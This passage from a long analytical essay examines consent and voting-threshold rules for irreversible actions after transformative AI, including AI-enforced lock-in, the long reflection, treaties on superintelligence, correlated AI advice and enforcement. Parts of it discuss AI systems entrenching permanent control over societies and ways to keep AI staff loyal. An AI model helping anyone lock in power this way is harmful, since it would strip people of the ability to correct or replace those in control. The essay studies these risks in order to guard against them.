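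Altering minds is the least obviously irreversible of these actions. The technology that changed a mind could often change it back, but the altered person may not want to. Forethought gives the example of a religious zealot who makes their own faith immune to any new evidence. Someone could also adopt a desire to obey a certain teacher, along with a desire to keep that desire. Parents, companies or governments might choose the values of the beings they create, and a dictator whose citizens all had built-in loyalty would not need to spy on them.

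Requiring wide agreement before adults could alter their own minds would be very intrusive. The danger to everyone else comes mainly from people who will hold power for a very long time and from those who design other minds in large numbers. A tiered consent rule could cover those two groups and leave most people alone.

For each of these actions there is also a version that people could more easily undo:

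| Action | More reversible version |
|---|---|
| Launching self-replicating probes | Launching probes that only observe and cannot copy themselves |
| Dividing up star systems for good | Granting permits that expire before anyone can settle there |
| Handing control to AI systems | Taking advice from AI systems while people keep the authority and skill to refuse it |
| Altering a mind permanently | Altering it for a month, after which the person decides again in their original state |
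| Setting up an AI-enforced constitution | Setting up an AI-enforced treaty that ends on a fixed date |

A rule could put the versions on the right in the lower tier, as it could with pilot projects.

### How AI could make an institution last

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove all the usual reasons rulers have failed to make their regimes last forever: foreign powers invade, leaders die, new technologies favor new values, and subjects rebel. AGI here means AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a human.

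The founders of such an institution would first have to record what they want. Written constitutions are short, and later judges disagree about them. An AI system trained to apply their values could answer questions the founders never considered. Digital error correction would keep the stored system intact for millions of years, and copies in many places would protect it from accidents.

The institution would also need its AI staff to stay loyal, but systems that learn on the job might gradually change their goals, as people do. For an important decision, the institution could start a fresh copy of the original system, tell it only what it needs to know, and follow its judgment. Forethought compares this to bringing back the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. The institution could also give many copies slightly different information and take a majority vote,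 which would cancel out random changes in their values.

Finally, the institution would have to prevent anyone from overthrowing it. If it began with military and economic dominance, it could build loyal AI systems that far outnumbered everyone else. It could then use them to stop others from making weapons of mass destruction, building a rival institution or leaving for uncontrolled parts of space.

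Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that an institution on Earth could last for millions of years, because it could halt all progress. Leaving aside alien civilizations, they think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are judging what is feasible, and they claim much less about whether anyone would do it. They also admit that they cannot identify and rule out every way an AI system's values might drift. Longer lives for rulers might also matter less than one would expect. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which ending aging would keep the average dictator in power for only four more years.

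Lock-in means that some feature of the world, such as who rules or by what values, can no longer be changed. Finnveden and colleagues instead define it by prediction, so that a feature becomes locked in when its long-run outcome was quite uncertain before and far fewer outcomes are likely afterward. Their definition covers a dictator who could give up power at any time but never will, and also a thoughtful society that has considered its values for centuries and is unlikely to change them, although it would still listen to a good argument. A consent rule based only on whether change is still possible would miss the dictator, while one based only on whether change is likely would treat the dictator and the thoughtful society alike.

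Lock-in may also have no clear starting point. A government might at first secure its power for only ten years, then use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 to secure the next 40. Forethought calls this lock-in escape velocity. Ten such periods would add up to 10,230 years. If the risk of losing power is 5 percent in every period, the government has about a 60 percent chance of surviving all ten. If the risk starts at 5 percent and halves each period, its chance of surviving indefinitely is about 90 percent. No single step would look like a permanent seizure of power, so a rule should require wide agreement for each extension, starting with the first.

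Some lasting institutions could be good, such as ones that protect basic human rights or prevent anyone from ever locking in bad values. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that an institution could resist all change except from a few approved sources, such as democratic votes or moral reflection. Creating one would still deserve wide agreement, because whoever chose the approved sources would decide who may shape the future.

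### Evidence and agreement

A rule can require that an irreversible action wait for evidence that it is safe, or for the agreement of those it affects. Meeting one requirement doesn't guarantee meeting the other, because a company could show that its AI system is safe without asking for anyone's consent, and a whole population could agree to a system that is dangerous.

Two proposals from November 2026 mainly require evidence. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, and a government power to block risky training. That power is a kind of veto, but it is based on safety rather than popularity. Instead of a vote, rules of this kind require a standard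 of proof, someone to judge whether a developer has met it, and a default for when the experts disagree.

Evidence is most useful for questions that people can test, such as whether operators can still correct an AI system. No test can show how humanity should divide the galaxies, because that depends on what people value and think is fair. An AI-enforced constitution raises both kinds of question. Experts can examine whether the AI systems would follow it, but not whether the rest of the world should have to live under it. Agreement offers little protection against a factual mistake that everyone shares, so the most serious actions on the list seem to need both evidence and agreement.

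### The long reflection and its successors

In the 2018 interviews, MacAskill said the long reflection would begin once the risk of extinction is close to zero. Perhaps ten billion people would then spend 10,000 years working out what is valuable, while locking in as little as possible. Ord adopted the idea in *The Precipice*. *What is existential security* quotes his strategy from that book, in which humanity reaches safety, then reflects, then achieves its potential.

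In the passages that MichaelA quotes, Ord says humanity has to be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape of what we are aiming at" before each bold and potentially irreversible action. He guesses that centuries of reflection would be worthwhile before major irreversible changes. Most of life and progress would continue during this period, which he compares to the Renaissance. MichaelA takes this to mean that people could still do things that are relatively minor or that they are already very confident are good. A tiered consent rule makes no exception for clearly good actions, so eradicating malaria mosquitoes would need a special vote under that rule but perhaps not during a long reflection.

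Requiring sufficient confidence is closer to setting a standard of evidence than to holding a vote. But for options that would close off many others, such as humanity deliberately ending its own existence, Ord suggests either delaying the ability to choose them or requiring "a large supermajority", as constitutions often do. He prefers this to a complete ban because people might conceivably learn that the option was right. For the same reason, he suggests that even a commitment to avoid existential catastrophe could be very difficult to overturn rather than permanent. Critics doubt that anyone could safely enforce such a long period of restraint, and MichaelA wrote in 2020 that probably nobody had a detailed answer to this.

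MacAskill has since proposed a broader goal called viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026) defines it as a stage from which society is well placed to reach one of the best possible futures, even if nobody yet knows what that future looks like. The long reflection is one form it could take. MacAskill compares humanity to travelers lost in the wilderness, who can sensibly climb to higher ground before they know where to go. Viatopia might include material abundance, very little risk of catastrophe, debates in which better arguments tend to win, and a wide variety of futures still possible. In *Better Futures* (2025), he adds that major decisions would come from thoughtful, reflective processes, which describes good decisions but doesn't give a rule for making them.

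The blog post *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) defends a shorter period of reflection. It accepts that nobody will freeze progress for 1,000 years, but argues that AI could soon do more thinking in a few years than people could in 1,000. Its main argument for reflecting is that earlier societies would have taken their worst practices into space. Settlers a few centuries ago might have spread slavery across the galaxy, and settlers today might spread factory farming.

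The post also shows how much could depend on the unresolved ethical question of how to value a population. Totalism adds up everyone's welfare. Critical-level theories subtract a threshold from each person's welfare before adding. If the threshold is 1 and settlers create 10 billion people with a welfare of 0.5 each, the result is worth +5 billion under totalism and −5 billion under the critical-level theory. Creating more such people makes the result better under totalism and worse under the critical-level theory. If the settlers cannot undo the settlement, they could cause a catastrophe by choosing the wrong theory, even though they meant well.

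The post concludes that private actors should not transform the universe through their own unplanned decisions. It does not say who should decide instead. Getting everyone to accept any process for deciding may be difficult, and *Viatopia and Buy-In* suggests that persuading all stakeholders is perhaps the main challenge for a deep reflection.

### Easier to stop than to start

An older proposal, *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), deals more directly with how much agreement to require. It argues that if a superintelligence's makers could give it any goal, they should have it act on humanity's coherent extrapolated volition. This is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had developed further together. The superintelligence would predict these wishes and act where they strongly agree.

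Yudkowsky wrote that it "should be easier to counter coherence than to create coherence", meaning that the AI would need less consensus to keep humanity out of a narrow range of futures than to steer it into one. His example is an 80 percent probability that people's distant future selves will value cheesecake enormously for reasons nobody today could understand. That would be a poor reason to fill everyone's life with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop people from destroying existing cheesecakes. Because predictions about the distant future are unreliable, Yudkowsky thought it was safer to follow them as warnings than as instructions.

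This resembles a tiered consent rule, but the agreement required depends on whether the AI is preventing something or steering people, rather than on whether its action is reversible. A program that steered people in a particular direction would need wide agreement even if the AI could easily end it, while a permanent ban on something narrow would need much less. That seems cautious in most cases, but a ban can be as irreversible as the action it prevents.

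Later in the same document, Yudkowsky partly withdrew the rule. He feared that it would make the programmers' first design too hard to replace, because people would need nearly unanimous agreement to remove the agreement requirement itself. He decided that a sufficiently strong majority might need the power to rewrite the whole system. The rule about stopping and starting could then be part of a later arrangement, if people wanted it. The same concern applies to any tiered consent rule, so its designers have to decide how much agreement is needed to change the rule itself.

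In this scheme, the AI estimates what people would want instead of holding a vote, so its decisions rest on evidence about agreement rather than on consent. A strong, settled preference held by 10 percent of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference held by 60 percent. Yudkowsky acknowledged that 80 percent of people might want to exclude the other 20 percent, and that he saw no way to rule this out without imposing his own values on everyone. As a safeguard, he considered appointing a "Last Judge", who would look at the predicted outcome and could only approve it or switch the system off.

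### The Statement on Superintelligence

The Future of Life Institute's statement of October 2025 calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until two conditions are met. The first, broad scientific consensus that superintelligence will be safe and controllable, is a standard of evidence, with scientists as the judges. The second, strong public buy-in, is a demand for agreement, so even a perfectly safe system would have to wait if the public didn't want it. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who signed the statement, describes it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense, which fits the first condition better than the second.

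The statement gives no way to measure either condition. Hardin reports a national poll in which 64 percent of Americans said that nobody should develop superintelligence until there is scientific agreement that it is safe and controllable. The poll shows support for waiting, but it doesn't establish what share of people would have to favor going ahead. It also covered only one country, while superintelligence would affect all of them. A small state could block the technology worldwide if buy-in meant a majority in every country, while a few large countries could decide for the rest if it meant a majority of the world's population.

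Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, turn the idea into a draft treaty. It sorts training runs by the number of calculations they use:

| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Needs approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

These tiers depend on size, which inspectors can check by locating and monitoring AI chips, rather than on whether anyone could undo the result. The upper limit is strict enough that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in 2025, used about four times the computation it allows. Better methods will make models trained within the limit more capable over time, so the treaty also restricts some research and lets its members change the limits.

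The United States and China would be the first members of the treaty's executive council, because no agreement would work without them. Scher and colleagues want few parties to have a say in changing the treaty, so that it can adapt quickly. This is practical, but far from the broad public agreement that the statement demands. The two governments could tighten the limits in time to prevent a disaster, but they might also be able to loosen them without asking the other countries.

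### Who counts, and what if they disagree?

The proposals that call for reflection or agreement leave much of the decision procedure open:

| Proposal | Who counts | What they must reach | What happens otherwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long reflection | Humanity, with no particular voting body | Sufficient confidence, or a large supermajority for options that close off many others | Humanity waits |
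| Viatopia | Not stated | Thoughtful, reflective decisions | Not stated |
| Deep reflection | Not stated | Careful thought before settling space | Not stated |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | Everyone alive at the start, through their predicted wishes | Strong agreement to steer, less to prevent | The AI asks a programmer or shuts down |
| Statement on Superintelligence | Scientists and the public | Broad consensus and strong buy-in | The ban continues |

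None of these proposals specifies a numerical threshold for agreement. The usual default is to wait until people agree, which is reasonable as long as the delay does little permanent harm. But people may never agree about what is valuable, however long they reflect. MacAskill suggested in 2018 that they could then compromise, with different parts of civilization pursuing different values. A group could settle on such a fallback before it begins to reflect, for instance by agreeing to divide space among its members if they still disagree after a century. The drawback is that members who like the fallback would have little reason to compromise during that century.

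Who gets to vote may be the most urgent question, because after transformative AI people could create voters. Forethought expects most new beings to be AI systems whose preferences someone has chosen. Suppose an irreversible action needs two-thirds of the votes, and only 3 billion of 10 billion people support it. If digital minds could vote, the supporters could win by creating 11 billion that agree with them, giving them 14 billion of 21 billion votes. If the threshold were higher, they would only need to create more. The group therefore has to decide who may vote before anyone can create voters. Yudkowsky would begin with the people alive at the time and let them decide later whether to include others. This would prevent anyone from manufacturing a majority at the start, without permanently excluding digital minds that may turn out to have interests of their own.

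## Could the rule free good reversible projects and still block irreversible catastrophes?

The number of correct actors (those who act on accurate moral beliefs) a group needs to stop irreversible catastrophes depends on the approval threshold. Suppose a group has *N* actors, *c* of them correct, and requires *k* approvals for any irreversible action. In the worst case, the other *N* − *c* actors vote for every catastrophe and against every good act.

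The correct actors can then block an irreversible catastrophe only if the others are too few to reach the threshold:

*c* ≥ *N* − *k* + 1.

They can pass an irreversible good act only if they reach the threshold by themselves:

*c* ≥ *k*.

If an irreversible action needs agreement from 15 of 20 actors, six who judge correctly can block a catastrophe, while a good irreversible action needs 15 to approve it. One actor is enough to start a good reversible project.

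| Correct actors out of 20 | Can start a good reversible project | Can always block an irreversible catastrophe | Can always pass an irreversible good act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | No | No |
| 1 to 5 | Yes | No | No |
| 6 to 14 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 15 to 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With at least six correct actors, the rule frees good reversible projects and blocks irreversible catastrophes, though it may also block good irreversible acts. Changing the threshold cannot remove this drawback, because the number of votes needed to pass an irreversible act and the number needed to block one always add up to *N* + 1, which is 21 here. If the group expected only three correct actors, it would need a threshold of 18 to be sure of blocking catastrophes. The three would then need 15 other votes to pass anything irreversible.

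The worst case is too pessimistic about many catastrophes, since even a completely selfish government has reason to vote against human extinction. It is more realistic when those who vote for the catastrophe gain at others' expense, and requiring wide agreement then offers little protection. For example, fifteen governments might approve an AI-enforced constitution that gives them permanent power over the other five, or over digital minds that have no vote.

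### Actors who are sometimes right

Most actors are neither always right nor always wrong. Suppose each of the 20 approves a bad act with probability 0.3 and a good one with probability 0.7, independently of the others. The formula for committee votes then gives these results:

| Approvals needed | Chance a bad act passes | Chance a good act passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | almost 100% |
| 11 | 1.7% | 95% |
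| 15 | 0.004% | 42% |

Raising the threshold from 11 to 15 makes wrongful approvals about 400 times rarer, but the group then blocks more than half of the good acts. If good and bad acts are equally common, the log-odds formula makes 15 the best threshold only if a wrongful approval is between about 880 and 4,800 times as bad as a wrongful block. That may be true of a catastrophe that ends civilization, but it is very unlikely to be true of a misplaced dam.

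A few reliable actors can change these chances a great deal. Suppose that some actors always vote correctly and the rest decide by tossing a coin. With a threshold of 15, the chances are:

| Correct actors out of 20 | Chance a bad act passes | Chance a good act passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 6 | 0% | 21% |
| 10 | 0% | 62% |
| 15 | 0% | 100% |

Three correct actors are enough to prevent most of the bad acts that a group of coin-tossers would allow. But even ten correct actors fail to pass a good act more than a third of the time.

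Adding more members can make this worse. Fey (2001) proved in *A Note on the Condorcet Jury Theorem with Supermajority Voting Rules* that a very large group almost always decides correctly if its members' average chance of voting correctly is above the required share of votes, and almost never does if the average is below it. With a 75 percent threshold and members who are right 70 percent of the time, a group of 20 passes 42 percent of good acts, a group of 100 about 16 percent, and a group of 1,000 fewer than one in a thousand. If members who don't know the right answer vote at random, more than half of a very large group must know it before the group reliably passes good acts at this threshold.

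Fey treats failing to decide as just as bad as deciding wrongly. A group worried about catastrophes would not, but it would still want a threshold that good acts can reach. In this example, a large group could set the threshold at 60 percent, well above the 30 percent support that a bad act gets and below the 70 percent that a good one gets.

### Voting more than once

A group that rejects an irreversible act can usually vote on it again. If an act passes a single vote with probability P, it passes at least one of *t* independent votes with probability

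1 − (1 − P)^*t*.

If a group can vote on an act up to ten times with a threshold of 15, a good act passes 99.5 percent of the time and a bad one 0.04 percent of the time. Both rates are better than with a single vote and a threshold of 11. A good act takes 2.4 rounds of voting on average to pass, so the delay is modest if the group votes once a year.

Repeated votes are much more dangerous with the lower threshold. At 11 approvals, a bad act has a 16 percent chance of passing at least once in ten votes, and about an even chance in 40. At 15 approvals, reaching an even chance would take about 16,000 votes. A group that allows repeated votes therefore has to choose its threshold with all future attempts in mind.

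Governments do hold repeat votes. Irish voters rejected the European Union's Lisbon Treaty in 2008 and approved it in a second referendum the next year. *The Second Referendum Phenomenon* (2010) reports public outrage at the idea of voting again to "get the answer right", and notes that there had been earlier second referendums in the EU.

The good results at 15 approvals depend on each vote being independent of the others. If the same 20 actors look at the same evidence ten times, they will probably vote the same way each time, and the good act will still have only a 42 percent chance of approval. Ten independent votes do better because they contain 200 judgments instead of 20. But a group with 200 independent judgments should pool them all, since a simple majority of the 200 would be wrong less than once in a million cases.

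A reasonable rule would therefore allow a new vote only on new evidence, and would show members how earlier votes went. Otherwise, supporters of a bad act could keep trying until some opponents were tired or absent. The prospect of another vote can also change how people vote now, as in Messner and Polborn's model, so the probabilities might not stay at 0.3 and 0.7.

### When actors share the same mistakes

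After transformative AI, many actors may ask similar AI systems for advice. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared the forecasts of three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions whose answers were already known. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.77, where 0 means no relation and 1 means they rise and fall together perfectly. For human forecasters, Spiro cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3.

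The effect on a vote can be large. Suppose that, with probability *r*, all 20 actors follow one shared source, which is right 70 percent of the time. Otherwise they judge independently as before. The correlation between any two votes is then *r*:

| Correlation between votes | Bad act passes with 11 approvals | Bad act passes with 15 approvals | Good act passes with 11 approvals | Good act passes with 15 approvals |
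|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7% | 0.004% | 95% | 42% |
| 0.2 | 7.4% | 6.0% | 90% | 47% |
| 0.77 | 23% | 23% | 76% | 63% |

If votes are independent, the higher threshold stops nearly all the bad acts that a majority would let through. But if the correlation between votes is only 0.2, it stops fewer than one in five of them and still blocks many more good acts than a majority would. Even unanimity would let through 6 percent of bad acts, because the actors all vote the same way when they follow the same mistaken source. Voting again would not help if the source keeps giving the same advice.

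The 0.77 figure probably overstates how similarly the models reason. Spiro measured error as the difference between a forecast and what happened, so an event that surprised everyone counts as a shared error. Two forecasters who both said 50 percent before every coin toss would have perfectly correlated errors, although neither did anything wrong. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues more broadly that whether models agree too much depends on what one assumes independence looks like and on which models and questions one includes.

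Other evidence avoids some of these problems. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on one leaderboard of 71 both answered a multiple-choice question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. More accurate models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore improve each actor's judgment without making the group's votes more independent.

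Kim and colleagues also found that a model grading other models tends to overrate those less accurate than itself, because it accepts wrong answers it would have given too. A group that uses one AI system to check another's safety could have the same problem.

It is less clear how much AI advice has already affected human judgment. Spiro detected no influence on the forecasting site Metaculus after ChatGPT appeared, but the study had only about a 23 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the one it estimated, and the site's users are unusually skilled. Before voting on an irreversible act, a group could have some members form their judgments without AI and others use AI systems trained on different data.

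### When bad projects can start too

In the lower tier, if each of the 20 actors again has a 0.3 probability of mistaking a bad project for a good one, there is a 99.9 percent chance that at least one would start it. The harm then depends on who may stop the project and how quickly.

Suppose it takes *m* votes to stop a project. In the worst case, the correct actors can end a bad project if *c* ≥ *m*, and can keep a good one going if *c* ≥ *N* − *m* + 1. These two minimums again add up to *N* + 1. If 11 of 20 votes can stop a project, one correct actor is enough to start a good one, but keeping it going may take ten. If any single actor may stop a project, the lower tier effectively requires unanimity.

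The lower tier nevertheless has an important advantage, which is that the group votes after it has seen some results. Suppose each actor is right 70 percent of the time about an untested project and 90 percent of the time after a month's trial:

| Votes needed to stop a project | Good projects stopped without a trial | Good projects stopped after a trial | Bad projects stopped after a trial |
|---|---|---|---|
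| 1 | 99.9% | 88% | almost 100% |
| 6 | 58% | 1.1% | over 99.9% |
| 11 | 1.7% | under 0.01% | over 99.9% |

Once the results are in, requiring either six or 11 votes to end a project works well. Requiring six gives more protection if some actors have a stake in continuing a bad project. But if the results are slow or hard to interpret, a six-vote rule would end many good projects.

A stopping threshold that is too low can also discourage people from starting projects. Suppose a project costs 10 to set up and then returns 3 a year for ten years. If there is a 10 percent chance each year that others will stop it before that year's return, it returns about 17.6 on average. If the chance is 40 percent, it returns only about 4.5, which is less than the setup cost, so a sensible actor would not start it.

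The speed of a decision matters at least as much as the number of votes it requires. If AI agents double the size of a harmful project every week, the project will be 256 times its original size by the time an eight-week procedure stops it. A small number of actors, perhaps three, could have the right to pause a project for a week while the whole group decides. Unless new evidence appears, each project should face only one such pause, because otherwise three opponents could keep it from ever running. Once a majority has ended a project, one actor should not be able to restart it the next day.

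An act that could physically be undone is still final if the people who want to undo it lack the power. For example, a company could switch off the AI system that manages a region's electricity, but if only the company has the controls, 19 votes against the system will not turn it off. A rule for undoing a project therefore has to settle, before the project begins, who can stop it, whether they have the necessary access, and who will pay to repair the damage. If the project later makes its owner strong enough to resist being stopped, it no longer belongs in the lower tier.

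A majority may also stop projects for bad reasons. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) warn in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* that majorities could ban things they don't care about but minorities value highly. Their example is psychedelic drugs, which most rich countries prohibit even though the drugs arguably do little harm to society. A tiered consent rule could reduce this danger by letting the group stop a project only if it harms people who have not agreed to take part, though members would then argue about what counts as harm.

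### Winning the missing votes

The rule works worst for good actions that are irreversible. Six actors who rightly want to release the malaria mosquitoes can start laboratory research on their own, but if the threshold for release is 15, they need nine more votes. If more evidence does not persuade the others, the six might offer them something in return for their votes.

Moorhouse and MacAskill consider trade of this kind on a much larger scale. They doubt that most people will come to hold the correct moral view and act on it, even with AI advice. They think a minority is more likely to do so, and that this minority could then bargain with everyone else. Suppose most people want a pleasant, familiar society, while a few want to create as much happiness as possible throughout the universe. The majority could have the Milky Way and the minority the other galaxies, and both groups would get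 almost everything they want.

The same reasoning applies to a vote. Suppose each of the six supporters gains 10 from the mosquito release and each of the other 14 actors loses 1. The supporters could compensate all 14 and keep 46 of their 60. But trade can also pass a bad act. Suppose six actors would each gain 10 from a permanent monopoly, while nine others would lose 1 each and the last five would lose 50 each. The six can buy nine votes for little more than 9 and reach the threshold, although the group loses 199 overall. If they had to compensate everyone they harmed, they would need 259 but gain only 60. A rule that allows such deals should therefore require supporters to compensate everyone who loses, not just those whose votes they need.

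Paying for votes also gives the rich more influence. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) notes that most democracies prohibit selling votes, while legislators routinely support each other's bills. Swapping votes would let an actor give up influence on an issue it cares little about in return for support on one it cares about a lot. Two groups could still swap votes to pass two bad acts, so outsiders would still need protection.

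Trade works best when people want different things. Moorhouse and MacAskill worry that after transformative AI, many groups may have preferences that are linear in resources, valuing a second galaxy as much as the first. If two groups each want every galaxy for a different purpose, neither can give up much without a large loss. They may do better if they can find something that serves both purposes, such as a society whose members are both very happy and very wise. But people who agree on what matters and disagree on the details can be especially hard to reconcile. Two groups that want to fill the universe with worship of different gods may each gain more from a deal with environmentalists than from one with each other.

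In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes another possible conflict, between people who want the future to remain recognizably human and people who think a great future would be radically different and perhaps belong to AI successors. Moorhouse thinks the two groups might be able to trade, for instance by agreeing to give successors some distant region and keep the rest for humans.

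Actors may fail to reach a deal even when it would benefit everyone. *Asymmetric Information Bargaining Problems with Many Agents* (Mailath and Postlewaite, 1990) studied decisions that need everyone's agreement when only each person knows how much they would gain or lose. Under fairly general conditions, the chance that the group approves a worthwhile project approaches zero as the group grows, because each person has a reason to exaggerate their losses in the hope of better terms. A threshold of 15 out of 20 reduces this problem because any five actors can refuse without blocking the project.

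The supporters may also disagree about who should pay. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* (2026) models a contract that takes effect only if at least 90 percent of 1,000 people sign it. Each signer then pays a dollar toward something that everyone values at one cent per dollar spent, so 900 signers would give each person nine dollars' worth of benefit. The contract still takes effect only about 33 percent of the time, because people are tempted not to sign in the hope that enough others will. Requiring all 1,000 signatures removes that temptation, but then one person's mistake can block the contract. If each person signed with 99 percent probability, all 1,000 would sign only about once in 23,000 attempts. A group of 20 would succeed 82 percent of the time, so this is a smaller problem for a few governments than for a large population.

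Some deals also have to be made early. In an example from *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?*, the United States and China each have an even chance of becoming dominant. The winner would control 10,000 units of resources and the loser 1. If each tenfold increase in resources is equally valuable to them, the gamble is worth only as much as a guaranteed 100 units, while an equal split would give each side 5,000. Both should therefore accept the split. But if one side's chance of winning rises above about 92 percent, that side will prefer the gamble and no longer agree to an equal split.

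A rule that always delayed irreversible agreements could therefore prevent one of the most valuable ones. Forethought suggests several ways to make early deals less risky, including expiry dates, limits on how much of their future resources people can commit, and clauses that cancel a deal if a later AI judge finds it was unwise when made. These provisions would also make 15 votes easier to get, since the actors would be giving up less. But an agreement that is about to expire may give both sides a reason to race for a stronger position.

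The loss if such trades fail depends on how narrow the range of very good futures is. In *Will morally motivated actors steer us towards a near-best future?*, MacAskill guesses that, if humanity survives, the future will on average be only 5 to 10 percent as good as it could be. If so, blocking irreversible good acts could lose a very large amount of value. A reader in the discussion thread replies that trade will probably also fail to reach the best futures, and that society might do better to keep improving from where it is. A tiered consent rule suits that approach because it lets people make many reversible improvements without first agreeing on a final goal.

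### Threats

An actor can also try to win votes by threatening to make things worse. Moorhouse and MacAskill give the example of Bob, who cares a lot about animals, and Alice, who doesn't. Alice can threaten to mistreat large numbers of animals unless Bob gives her what she wants. Bob loses whether or not he gives in. People with the correct moral view may be less willing to make such threats, so they could lose much of their influence even if nobody carries out a threat.

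Threats that people do carry out could be much worse. In the notes to *Convergence and Compromise*, Moorhouse and MacAskill suppose that 1 percent of all resources goes into making the worst things possible. If bad things count as much as good ones, the value of the future falls by only two percentage points. If they count 100 times as much, the total is

0.99 − 100 · 0.01 = −0.01,

so the future is worse than nothing even if people use the other 99 percent perfectly.

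A tiered consent rule could make threats easier in both tiers. In the upper tier, six actors who have nothing against the malaria mosquitoes could refuse to approve them until the supporters pay. Moorhouse and MacAskill are less worried about threats to withhold something good, because a threat of direct harm usually gives more leverage for the same effort. But the lower tier could allow threats of direct harm. Alice could start mistreating animals as a supposedly reversible project, and offer to stop in return for Bob's vote on an irreversible one. Ending the project would not undo the suffering it had already caused. The lower tier should therefore exclude projects that cause severe suffering, even if people can stop them quickly.

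The group could also cancel any approval that depended on a threat, provided it learns of the threat before the act takes place. But a threat would be hard to define. Moorhouse and MacAskill point out that existing laws against blackmail and extortion do not cover every threat that destroys value. A government that offers its vote in return for new hospitals might be making a fair trade, or it might be opposing a project only to get paid. One test is whether it would have opposed the project if nobody could have paid for its vote. Other governments can rarely know that, but they could require each member to state its objections publicly before bargaining begins.

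## Who would enforce the rule, and could it become permanent itself?

An approval threshold binds only if someone can stop an actor who ignores it. Suppose 20 governments agree that launching self-replicating space probes requires 15 approvals, and one of them launches a probe anyway. The other 19 can punish that government, but no craft launched later will catch the probe. An enforcer would have to notice the preparations and be strong enough to halt them, and a body that strong might be hard to get rid of.

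Agreement among the leading actors is not enough. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States alone stopped advancing its AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, another country would probably catch up within a couple of years.

The group also needs a threshold for enforcement. If acting against a violator takes the same 15 votes, a government that breaks the rule needs only five allies to block action. The United Nations has a more severe version of this problem. *Negotiation Process-Design Is Key for Article 109 UN Charter Review* (Bellion-Jourdan, 2026) cites John Ruggie's description of the UN's core as an enforcement mechanism "with teeth" but subject to a great-power veto. The great powers, which are the hardest countries to stop, can therefore block any enforcement against themselves.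 If the threshold is very low, however, a few governments could use a false accusation as an excuse to attack a rival. One compromise is to let a small minority order an inspection but require a majority before anyone uses force.

### How a pause could become permanent

In 2021 the economist Robin Hanson criticized the idea of a long reflection. His argument starts with the many small choices people make in the same direction, which can add up within a few decades to changes that would be enormously expensive to reverse. A family that buys a car can sell it again, but once millions of families have cars and towns have grown up around roads, hardly anyone would pay to go back. The change is then irreversible in practice, although nobody took an irreversible action.

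Preventing all such change for centuries would require control over a vast number of everyday decisions. Hanson says this would be far more intrusive than preventing a few exceptional dangers, such as nuclear war or pandemics, and would deserve the name "world government". People living under it would get used to a static world of debate about values, and many would come to think of it as ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, a small group could keep it going forever.

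The last two steps reinforce each other. Suppose ending the regime takes 15 of 20 votes. If each member independently has a 70 percent chance of wanting to end it, a vote succeeds 42 percent of the time. If habit lowers that chance to 50 percent, a vote succeeds only 2 percent of the time. The size of that drop is a guess, and some people might resent the restrictions more over time. But a regime that controlled schools and public debate could influence whether people grew used to the restrictions or resented them.

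Hanson drew on Stocker (2020). *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* doubts that a long reflection could begin or last. Humanity would first have to remove the main risks to its existence, and Stocker asks how it could do so without making momentous, irreversible decisions. Individuals and groups would then have to give up short-term gains for perhaps 10,000 years, which might require authoritarian institutions. Stocker also suspects that people cannot solve moral philosophy in a vacuum, and asks why a society that had reflected for 10,000 years would want to stop.

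In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill called part of the problem the lock-in paradox, meaning that humanity may need to lock in some institutions to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. Hanson replied in a review of the book, *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, that a central power able to promote reflection or limit competition between nations could itself freeze values. MacAskill's later list of conditions for viatopia has the same tension, since it includes keeping many futures possible but also enough stability that the structures protecting this openness "cannot be easily overturned" (Forethought). If those structures turned out to be bad, that stability would make them hard to replace.

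Hanson doubts that AI by itself would make values permanent, because firms and nations can last indefinitely but their values still change, and because old software stops working well. Finnveden and colleagues think people could use AI to keep values stable. If they are right, an AI-run enforcer could preserve a badly designed consent rule as reliably as a good one.

### The objection from growth

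*Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) raises a related objection based on economic growth. After 200 years, the economy would be roughly 360 times larger at 3 percent annual growth, and seven times larger even at 1 percent. Such growth brings radical change, so a 200-year reflection could prepare for that change only by blocking it first. Goldstein and Salib wonder whether this would mean banning space settlement and AI development. If the long reflection is instead compatible with growth and open debate, they suggest, liberal societies have already been engaged in it for centuries, and it is unclear what its supporters want to add.

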